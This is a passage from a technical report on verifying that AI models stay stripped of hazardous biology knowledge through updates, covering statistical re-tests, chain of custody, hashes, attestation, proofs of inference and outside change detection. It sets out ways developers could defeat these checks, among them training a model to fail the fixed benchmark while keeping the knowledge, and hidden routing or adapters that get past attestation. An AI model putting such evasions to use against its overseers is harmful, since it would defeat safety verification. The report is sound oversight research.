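Medical regulators know this problem from drug trials, where it is called bio-creep. A new drug may win approval by being not much worse than an existing one, and the next drug by being not much worse than that. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same effect in medical software that its makers keep updating. Simple policies compare each update with either the currently approved version or the first approved version. In simulations, bio-creep was common under policies with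 no limit on the error rate across updates. Policies with such a limit controlled it and still approved most useful changes.

Feng and colleagues' test also assumes that a change is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. A rule that passes any update without a statistically significant rise is easier to pass when the test is small and noisy. For a removal claim, their approach means choosing a margin, say three points above A, and passing A.1 only if the upper confidence limit on its rise is below that margin. With two separate sets of 1,273 questions, the one-sided 95% limit is 3.0 points above the measured rise, so even an update with no measured rise would have an upper limit right at about the margin.

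Asking both models the same questions makes the test much sharper. Let *g* be the number of questions that A.1 gets right and A got wrong, and *l* the number that it gets wrong and A got right. The rise is (*g* − *l*)/*n*, and its standard error is

> √( *g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n* ) / *n*

With *g* = 45 and *l* = 20, the score rises by 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.63. The 95% interval is 0.7 to 3.2 points, so the rise is statistically significant. A comparison using separate sets of questions could not have detected it.

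Pairing helps only if most answers stay the same. A model that has lost the knowledge may be guessing, and an update may change its guesses. If both models guessed independently with 32% accuracy, about 554 answers would differ and the standard error would return to 1.85 points. Averaging over several orders of the options, or using the probabilities the model gives to each answer, would remove some of this noise.

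With A as the fixed reference, the second of the ten updates would almost certainly fail.

### One error limit for all updates

A fixed reference stops the slow rise, but each test can still pass a bad update by chance. If a test lets an unacceptable version through 5% of the time, and the developer proposes ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

> 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

After 50 it is 92%. A developer who keeps adjusting an update until it passes would therefore succeed in the end.

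Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, set one limit δ on the chance of ever approving a bad version. Leaving aside a small reserve for errors about the reference, update number *r* gets the share

> δ_r = 6δ / (π² *r*²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these shares never add up to more than δ, however many updates follow. The method was tested on two AI systems that analyse data and make decisions, one about whether drug products are equivalent and one about whether to launch product features. The target was a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Without validation, the rate reached 9.8% in one system and 18.3% in the other. With validation, the highest rates were 4.5% and 4.4%, and the systems kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given.

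The next table applies these shares to the removal test, with δ = 5%, a margin of three points and the standard error of 0.63 from the example above. It uses a normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest error rates.

| Update | Allowed chance of error | Largest measured rise that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 1.8 points |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 1.5 points |
| 10th | 0.03% | 0.8 points |
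| 50th | 0.001% | 0.3 points |

The test slowly gets stricter with each update. To keep the allowance at the tenth update the same as at the first, the verifier would need a little over three times as many questions.

The guarantee requires new test data for each update, but WMDP is a fixed set of questions. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new version matches the reference's decisions on every stored test case and errs on everything else. That version would pass a fixed benchmark perfectly. A developer could likewise train A.1, deliberately or not, to fail the 1,273 public questions while retaining knowledge of the subject. Sun and colleagues can easily simulate new data, but questions about pathogens need experts. Li and colleagues paid about $48 a question for WMDP, and at that rate a new set of 1,273 would cost at least $61,000.

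Generated questions could reduce that cost. *RippleBench* (2025) uses existing knowledge repositories to generate over 350,000 questions from the topics in WMDP's biology questions, sorted by their distance from those topics. The nearest level has at least 2,600 questions, enough for two separate sets the size of WMDP's biology set. The generated questions probably test less specialised knowledge than the expert ones, so a sensible re-test would mix them with a smaller private set.

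### The Code's "similarly safe or safer" test

The EU Code of Practice already has a formal way to rely on an earlier model's assessment. Appendix 2 of its safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular systemic risk. Under EU law, A.1 counts as the same model as A, so the test is mainly useful for successors such as B, though a verifier could use a similar test for updates.

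A model can serve as a reference only if it reached the market before the chapter was published, or if it completed the full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the AI Office received a report. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and the Code assumes that developers know this about their own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

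The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. On relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are at or below the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. No known difference between the models, for example in tools or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

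The second condition needs some tolerance. Without it, a model as capable as the reference would have only about a one in 16 chance of scoring no higher on any of four independent benchmarks. But the Code also lets developers disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, and scores can rise gradually through a series of such gains. To counter this, the Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information. Together, these rules should make uncertainty count against the new model, so the 3.6-point sampling error isn't permission for it to score 3.6 points higher.

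If a model passes for a particular risk, the developer need not arrange independent external evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release to assess it. The developer also need not update the report every six months or publish a summary of it if the model passes for every identified risk or as a whole. The developer must still complete the rest of the full assessment before release.

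If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete all the steps it had skipped. The Code does not require the developer to withdraw the model in the meantime. Six months is a long time for a removal claim to rely on a comparison with a model whose assessment no longer holds.

On its face, the Code allows B to pass by comparison with A and then serve as the reference for the next model. B would have completed a full assessment, less the exempted parts, and Appendix 2 doesn't require a reference to have qualified without exemptions. A regulator might read "completed" more strictly. The Code also has no rule that later models lose their status when the first reference does.

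Every model in the chain must also meet the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk, again with a safety margin, and those criteria stay the same when the reference changes. If they correspond to 70% on a test of hazardous capability, no model in the chain may score above that. But scores could still rise from 32% to 52%, and a removal verdict with a threshold of 45% would have failed along the way. So the conditions can limit the risk without keeping a removal claim true.

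A developer could compare B with a model from before the Code that never had any knowledge removed. B could then regain everything A lacked and still score no higher than that model. A verifier should therefore accept only A, or another artifact with its own removal verdict, as the reference for a removal claim.

### Can the first verdict cover later variants?

A verifier could avoid some re-tests by allowing for later changes in the first test. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case for a hypothetical model. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, plus further training with about 10% as much computation as pretraining. When later changes use up this allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

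Their model took 10²⁶ operations to pretrain, so 10% of that is 10²⁵ operations, about 800,000 times the computation used in O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack. At the chip price used earlier, one test run of that size would cost about $33 million. A developer would have to extrapolate from smaller runs, and the sketch lists trend forecasts among its evidence.

Suppose instead that the verifier chose a budget *b* they could afford, fine-tuned A with it, and found that A stayed below the threshold *t*. As explained earlier, the verdict would carry over to variants made within *b* if the verifier had tried every possible run, but they will have tried only a few. Write *E*_tried for the runs they tried and *E*_b for all possible runs within the budget. Then

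> max { *T*(*e*(*w*)) : *e* in *E*_tried } ≤ max { *T*(*e*(*w*)) : *e* in *E*_b }

The test measures the left side, but the claim about variants holds only if the right side is below *t*. The inference is sound only if one of the tried runs restored at least as much knowledge as any run a customer might carry out.

Sun and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their AI analysts. If an analyst can follow only a fixed set of paths, and each path computes a decision from the data, the validator can test a rule that gives a positive result whenever any path would. Later changes that keep to those paths need no new simulation. This works because the validator can check every path, but nobody can try every set of fine-tuning data.

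The premise is plausible for ordinary updates to a filtered model. The verifier trains A on concentrated text about the removed subject. A general update of the same size contains far less of that text, so it should teach the model less about that subject, and the WikiText experiment supports this. If A was filtered and withstood 305 million tokens of hazardous text, it seems reasonable for the verdict to cover A.1 after 250 million tokens of general post-training, with a quick test as a safeguard.

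The premise is much weaker for an unlearned model. In Fan and colleagues' Qwen model treated with NPO, training on an unrelated task restored as much of the removed capability as training on the removed material, which looks like the worst case. A verifier who had stopped training on the removed material a little early could have passed a model that training on the unrelated task would push over the threshold.

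Whatever the removal method, the verdict for A-Med can turn out wrong if someone trains the model on data the verifier never tried. *SHRED* (2026) looked for longer words from WMDP's correct answers in the texts that researchers usually use for unlearning. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. Training on those texts therefore can't teach a model everything it needs to answer the questions, and a company with a different corpus might restore more of the capability with the same number of tokens.

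It also matters whether the budget counts all tokens or only relevant ones. The hypothetical A-Med corpus described earlier has 3 billion tokens, 300 million of them on infectious disease. That is about ten times a limit of 305 million total tokens, but just within a limit of 305 million relevant tokens. Counting total tokens is safer and requires no judgement about relevance.

Tokens from successive fine-tuning runs count towards the same budget. If one company uses 200 million tokens to make A-Med and a hospital uses another 200 million to adapt it, the result is outside a budget of 305 million even though each run was within it. Somebody therefore has to keep a running total from A onwards. The budget doesn't cover averaging the weights of two variants, because that isn't a fine-tuning run.

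A pass for one variant is weak evidence about other variants of the same model. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, with different results on different benchmarks even within one model family. The paper concludes that the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually in the best position to test the result. This applies to testing knowledge as well as refusals, though refusals may be easier to disturb. For A-Med, that developer is the medical company, which may never have run such a test.

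### Access for a re-test

What the verifier can do depends on how much access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Main access to the model | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, visible reasoning, versions without refusal training, safety classifiers switched on or off | Minor updates and low-risk models |
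| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, probabilities of output tokens, control of sampling | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the result |

For removal claims, the size of an update does not reliably indicate which access level the verifier needs. Even if A.1 is a minor update, the verifier needs AL2 if the developer used unlearning, both to fine-tune A.1 and see how easily the knowledge returns, and to get token probabilities, which reveal likely answers that don't appear in the model's output. Charnock and colleagues add that these probabilities reduce the variance of the results, which helps with the sampling error described above. AL1 is more defensible for a small update to a model trained on filtered data, provided the developer also shows that it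 filtered the new data. If the developer excised experts, the verifier has to inspect the weights to check that they are gone, which requires more access than AL2.

B's verifier also needs to know how B was trained. AL2 provides no more information about training data than AL1, mainly a list of excluded and sensitive topics, because Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had disclosed more. Only AL3 includes details of how the developer produced and filtered synthetic text. But a developer can mix levels, so B's developer could provide AL2 access to the model and AL3 information about its data.

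Paired tests require the developer to keep A available after A.1 replaces it, which is easy to overlook. A's stored answers are enough if the verifier only repeats the old questions, but the verifier can't ask a retired model new ones. Charnock and colleagues also recommend stable access to superseded versions, so that others can replicate the results.

Time may be the tightest limit. All three levels allow at least 20 business days, the period described as appropriate for most systemic risks in the Code, but outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that ships an update every fortnight can't give each one 20 days, which is another reason to keep full tests for selected releases. Even after a full test, the version that reaches users may differ from the one tested, because the developer may go on changing the model while the verifier works.

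## Linking the evaluated model to the one being served

A removal verdict helps a user only if the service they use runs the exact model that the verifier tested. The evidence linking the two is called the chain of custody, after the criminal law term for the record of who held a piece of evidence and when. For most deployed models, the only public evidence linking the tested model to the served one is a shared name.

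### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot identifier names one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name whose underlying version can change. Aliases let a customer's software use each new version without anyone rewriting it, but a verdict attached to an alias can go out of date as soon as the underlying version changes.

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten model releases under the alias deepseek-chat between May 2024 and December 2025, from V2-0517 to V3.2, two of them a week apart. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias at another model, V4-Flash, and scheduled the alias to end on 24 July.

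Putting a version number in the name did not stop the model behind it from changing. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-v4-flash with one of the same architecture and size that it had "only re-post-trained", which is how A becomes A.1. On 10 September it retired that model and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. A third name, deepseek-flash, has had one model upgrade since September. In November DeepSeek let customers switch on web search and page reading for it, so a verdict reached without retrieval would not cover every use of that name.

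DeepSeek disclosed these changes with dates and descriptions. Other providers also reuse names. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that the alias gpt-5.6 routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, and OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant that kept the same name.

One model can also be served under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In the notation used earlier, they share *w* and differ in *c*. Anthropic presents the safeguards as protection against misuse and does not claim to have removed the knowledge. A verifier who asked Fable about pathogens and got only refusals would have tested the safeguards and learned nothing about what Mythos can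 do.

Routing queries to another model can mislead a tester even more. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But tests of dangerous capabilities consist of the kind of question most likely to trigger such a safeguard, so a large part of a score attributed to Fable 5 could come from Opus 4.8's answers.

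Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model identifier since the Claude 4.6 generation refers to one fixed set of weights, even though it no longer contains a date. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around those weights can still change, so *w* is fixed but part of *c* is not. A change to the sampling logic alone could justify rechecking an unlearned model.

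### What outsiders can check

The Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026, measures how much of the chain of custody outsiders can see. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, that serve other developers' models.

One rater used public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about the nine companies, and recorded the evidence for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. When every company scored zero on a question, they looked for counterexamples. Four questions applied only to the hosts.

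The nine companies scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. The totals include topics such as how much notice customers get before a company retires a model, so the individual answers are more useful for judging a capability-removal claim.

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
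| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety documents | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders trace a response to the evaluation of the served version | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results, so an auditor who queries gpt-5-2025-08-07 can't tell whether the results apply to it.

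Anthropic is the partial exception. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Such a maximum is a cautious basis for a removal claim, because the released snapshot can't have scored higher if it was among those tested. But it is a poor baseline for later comparisons, because an update could score well above the released snapshot and still be below the maximum.

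The served model can also differ by host. Together AI discloses that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing its precision. Microsoft's Azure serves OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own interface lacks. AWS Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service. If other companies host A, A.1 may therefore replace it on one service and not on another.

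No second rater scored the companies independently in the study, so nobody knows how far two raters would agree. Meta's service was partly closed to outsiders at the time. The scores describe one period, and providers change their documentation often. The most important limit is that a zero means the public can't check something, not that the company has no internal record of it. A regulator or a verifier with a contract may be able to see records that the Scorecard could not count.

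### Hashes and signed files

A cryptographic hash replaces the name with something computed from the weights themselves. A hash function *H* turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. When the verifier tests A, they record

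> *h*_w = *H*(*w*) and *h*_c = *H*(*c*)

where *c* is now a written file that lists the system prompt, sampling settings, classifiers, tools and retrieval sources. The verdict then refers to these two strings instead of to a product name. It covers a served model if later evidence shows that both hashes are still the same.

The hash has to cover all the weights the served model uses. The hash in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) covers both a frozen base model and an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the base. If a verifier hashed only the base file, a provider could load an adapter that restored the removed knowledge and the hash would still match.

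It is also sensible to hash each weight matrix separately and then hash the list of results. If A.1's overall hash differs from A's, the list shows which matrices changed. For a model treated with REX, it would also show whether the removable experts are gone. The verifier should hash the numbers in a fixed order and format, so that saving the same weights in a different file format doesn't produce a false alarm.

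A hash shows that a model has changed, but not by how much. Altering one weight, retraining the whole model, and compressing it to 4 bits all produce a new hash. A mismatch therefore means only that the evaluation's verdict no longer carries over automatically.

If the verifier tests A through the developer's interface and the developer supplies the hash, the hash may belong to a different file. The verifier therefore has to hash the same weights they test, which requires either a copy of those weights or hardware that both sides trust.

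To sign a model file, the developer encodes its hash with a private key that only they hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. This is useful when one company sends weights to another. The medical company, for example, can check that it is building A-Med on A and not on a checkpoint from before the removal. But a developer can also sign a false removal claim, and the signature on A stays valid after A.1 has replaced it. A provider could show a customer A's signed file while its servers run a different model.

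The same gap affects the best practice that Abraham and Bucknall found among hosts. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. An evaluator sees only the hash that Replicate reports and has to trust Replicate to run the matching version, so Abraham and Bucknall go a little too far in concluding that the evaluator can later verify that the served artifact is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. A hash is still much better than an alias, because an honest host can't accidentally change the model without changing its identifier.

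### Attestation

Secure hardware can supply the missing evidence about what a remote machine is running. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor whose contents even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement from that hardware about the software and weights inside. For a language model, it could work like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that this stops the provider from replaying an old report.
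2. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it.
3. That software loads the model, computes *h*_w and adds it to the report.
4. The processor signs the report, including the nonce, with a key tied to the hardware.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those recorded at the evaluation.

This protection takes little extra computation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from one H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, it fell by 15%. A frontier model spread over many chips might lose more. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main barrier, since providers have to install the hardware, offer attestations and publish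 hashes of their models. If they don't, outsiders have to rely on statistical tests of a model's answers.

A matching hash shows which software is running but not whether it is trustworthy. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) concludes that a hash identifies known good code only if somebody has audited the corresponding source code and can rebuild it with the same result. If the serving program inside the enclave contained a rule that forwards biology questions to a different model, the hardware would still correctly attest to that program and to A's weights. The verifier would not notice the rule unless they could read the program.

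Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, explains that the basic measurement covers only what the enclave contains when it starts. To detect later changes, such as a provider loading an adapter an hour after the attestation, the machine has to log a hash of each file it opens, in a record that software can add to but not rewrite.

An attestation also covers only one machine, and a large service has thousands. Even if the verifier has checked a machine that runs A, a router may send the next user's question to a different one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* addresses this by having the enclave sign a record for every answer that links the hash of the weights, the inputs, the system prompt and the output, so users can check the answers they receive. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* extends the protection to the routers by running them inside enclaves.

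Retrieval and tools are harder to cover, because the documents and results usually come from computers outside the enclave. A signed record of the full input would reveal a scientific abstract added to the prompt only to someone who could see the input or knew what its hash should be. If a removal verdict was reached without retrieval, the verifier could require the attested software to refuse all outside sources, or to accept only those listed in *c*.

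All of this depends on the hardware. Imamura leaves physical attacks out of the security analysis but acknowledges that cheap ones exist. That is a serious gap here, because the provider whose claim is being tested often physically controls the machines. A verifier who suspects the provider of cheating would want the machines in a building the provider doesn't control.

### Testing inside the enclave

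Imamura's main proposal would let a verifier link test results to a model even when the developer refuses to share the weights. The developer loads the private artifact into an enclave that runs a public auditing program. The program hashes the artifact and runs the tests, and the hardware signs a report with the hash, the test settings and the result. If the serving enclave later attests to the same hash, the verifier knows that the served artifact is the one that produced this result, without having seen it.

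Imamura designed the method mainly for source code but says it could also cover model weights. The prototype ran a security scanner on Python code, which takes far less computation than fine-tuning a large model to test whether removed knowledge returns. The same logic applies to removal claims, but nobody has shown that the method works for them at full scale.

The developer also chooses which reports to publish, so it could run the audit many times and show only the favourable results. Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the report prescribe the test settings in advance. For a removal claim, they should also require a count of all attempts, because a developer who keeps trying will eventually pass by chance.

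### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require trust in a hardware manufacturer. The provider publishes a commitment *C*_W, a short string that fixes the weights *W* much as a hash does. With each answer *y*, it can then prove that

> *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *x* is the prompt, *r* is the random seed that determines how words are chosen, and *F* is the model's computation. Anyone with the proof can check it without having the weights.

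Until recently, cryptographic proofs of inference were very slow to produce. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a system that needs 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token. On one GPU, it proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof was 135 MiB, and a single processor core checked it in 19 seconds.

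That is still 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens in the first place. At 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, a proof costs about $16 per million tokens, which is too much for every answer from a busy service. But a verifier doesn't need a proof of every answer. Suppose a provider secretly uses another model for 1% of its answers, and the verifier picks 300 past answers at random and demands proofs. The chance of picking at least one substituted answer is

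> 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At Solberg's price, 300 proofs of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $19 in total and take one GPU less than eight hours. The provider would have to log its prompts, seeds and answers. The verifier would have to choose which answers need proofs after users had received them, because a provider that knew in advance could use the evaluated model for those answers alone.

Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal arithmetic, and its results vary slightly with the chip and the number of requests it handles at once. A proof needs exact results, so Sable replaces the model with a version that computes only in whole numbers. On a sample of encyclopaedia text, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The new version is quantised, and quantisation can bring back unlearned knowledge, so a removal verdict on the original may not hold for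 it. The verifier should therefore run the removal tests on the whole-number version, which is the one the proofs cover.

Sable's proofs also reveal a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models or a small number of audits. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, hides the weights. It proved inference for a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion, and its proofs are about 19 MB per request. By default, though, each proof checks only one token, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

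*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that gives up some certainty to gain speed. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The proof is about 3.4 MB and takes 12 milliseconds to check. Each check covers a small part of the computation and can miss cheating elsewhere, so confidence requires many checks.

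Whichever system the provider uses, the proof covers one answer to one complete prompt. If retrieval placed a paper in the prompt, the proof shows that the model answered correctly with that paper, not that it could have done so without it. The proof covers safety classifiers and tools only if the provider includes them in the computation. A proof is also useless if it refers to the wrong weights. *VRMaaS* (2026), which applies such proofs to models that score other models' answers, requires every proof to match a commitment registered beforehand, so that a provider can't present a valid proof about one checkpoint as a proof about another.

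### A register entry

Hashes, attestations and proofs all need reference values to compare with, so somebody has to keep a list of them. The table shows how a public register could record three of the invented models, assuming that the developer filtered A's training data. The verifier's threshold on hazardous biology is 45%, and all the figures and shortened hashes are invented.

| Field | A | A.1 | A-Med |
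|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier | a-2026-11-02 | a-2026-12-01 | a-med-1 |
| Alias | "a" until 1 December 2026 | "a" from 1 December 2026 | None |
| Hash of weights | 7c1e…a94f | 20bd…6e13 | e85a…03c7 |
| Hash of configuration | 51f0…d2b8 | 51f0…d2b8 | Not reported |
| Parent | None | 7c1e…a94f | 7c1e…a94f |
| Change | Trained from scratch on filtered data | 250 million tokens of general post-training, put through the original filter | 3 billion tokens of clinical and biomedical text |
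| Verdict | Holds: 32% as released, 41% after the strongest fine-tuning run tried | Holds provisionally: 33% on the quick test | None |
| Scope | No retrieval, up to 305 million tokens of further training | No retrieval, up to 55 million tokens of further training | None |
| Expiry | 2 May 2027, or on any listed trigger | 2 May 2027, or on any listed trigger | Full test due before use |

The verdict on A.1 is provisional because it rests partly on the fine-tuning tests of A, and it should expire no later than the verdict on A. Those tests covered 305 million tokens of training, and the update used 250 million, so they cover only 55 million more tokens of training on A.1. A-Med was trained on 3 billion tokens, far beyond the tested amount, so none of A's results apply to it, even though it started from the same weights.

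The parent field lets a verifier correct mistakes. If a better test shows in January that A still had the knowledge, the verifier can follow the hashes to every variant whose verdict depended on A, such as A.1, and suspend those verdicts too.

If providers logged every component change, as Abraham and Bucknall propose, the configuration hash would stay up to date. If the provider also uses proofs of inference, the entry must include the commitment *C*_W, which is generally a different string from the file's hash. With Sable, anyone who has the open weights can recompute the commitment. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights and can be used for at most 688,127 batches, so a busy provider would periodically have to register a new commitment and show that it refers to the same model.

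The verifier should sign the verdict, and the developer should sign the statement of what changed, so that each is responsible for what they know. The developer could still leave A.1 off the register, but if A's servers offer attestations, the new weights would produce a hash that matches no entry, and anyone checking would notice. The medical company may never report A-Med either, and if it runs the model on its own computers without attestation, nobody outside the company will see its hash. The safest rule is that a model whose hash is unlisted or unknown has no removal verdict, whatever its name or parent model.

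## Detecting from outside that a model has changed or has been derived from another

Hashes, attestations and proofs need the provider's cooperation. Without it, an outsider can only send prompts to a service and study the answers. Statistical tests on those answers can detect that the model has changed, in some cases for less than a dollar a year. Related tests can show that one model was derived from another.

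A change-detection test chooses between two hypotheses about the weights *w*₀ at a first check and *w*₁ at a later one:

> H₀: *w*₁ = *w*₀, against H₁: *w*₁ ≠ *w*₀

A test raises a false alarm if it rejects H₀ when the weights are the same, and misses a change if it fails to reject H₀ when they differ. Its power is the share of real changes it detects at a fixed false-alarm rate. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed changes, so researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

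The outsider can't see the weights, so the test compares the distributions of the answers. These distributions also depend on the configuration *c* and, slightly, on the chips and software that run the model. A rejection therefore means that something about the service changed, but not necessarily the weights.

False alarms add up when checks are frequent. With a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly checks would produce about 438 a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that uses e-values, numbers that average at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. If a monitor multiplies the e-values from successive checks, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 without a change is at most one in 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

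### Comparing samples of text

The least demanding tests need only the text of the answers. In model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced in *Model Equality Testing*, the tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference. The reference can be the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. Let *k* count the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

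> MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two reference answers to a prompt, and *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the service. If both sources have the same distribution, answers agree as often across the two groups as within them, and the MMD is zero. To judge whether a measured MMD is too large to be chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the MMD each time.

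Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each source, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts. Their test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models at a 5% false-alarm rate. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts were encyclopaedia passages. A tester therefore doesn't have to guess the subject of an update.

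In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as if the provider had substituted another model.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduce each text to a number, such as its word count or how positive it sounds. They then compare two collections of texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

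> *D* = max_x | *F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*) |

where *F*(*x*) is the share of texts with a value of at most *x*. An update might arrive while the tester is still collecting text, so they also tested mixtures of two OpenAI models. Word count worked best. With 11,000 texts in each collection, it detected a shift of three percentage points in the mixture 97% of the time, but it never detected a shift of two points.

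The method needs so much text because a small shift produces a small *D*. If a share δ of the texts switches to the new model, *D* is δ times its value for a complete switch. On one measure, a complete switch gave 0.365, so a four-percentage-point shift should give 0.0146, and Dima and colleagues measured 0.015. With *n* texts in each collection, the smallest *D* that is significant at the 5% level is about 1.36 √(2/*n*), or 0.013 for 22,000 texts. Detecting a shift half as large therefore takes four times as many texts.

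They give no cost per test. Generating 11,000 texts as long as those from their two models would cost about $14 to $37 at the GPT-4.1 price of $12 per million output tokens. They tested mainly OpenAI models that have since been retired and report no changes in live services.

A newer method gets by with very short answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick an item from a short list, such as a number or a colour. Models have stable and distinctive preferences when they pick "at random". The test puts five such prompts to the service 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per prompt. A chi-squared test gives a *p*-value for each prompt, and the test statistic combines them:

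> *T* = (1/5) Σ_j tan( π (½ − *p*_j) )

A *p*-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one of 0.001 adds 318. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined *p*-value is about 0.005, so a single revealing prompt can be enough.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, by substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. In simulations, it also identified the substitute from a list of known candidates almost perfectly. These are strong results for detecting a different model, but the experiment didn't include small updates to a single model, the harder case for a silent A.1.

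### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. These numbers carry far more information than one sampled word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record its log probabilities. The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages over several requests:

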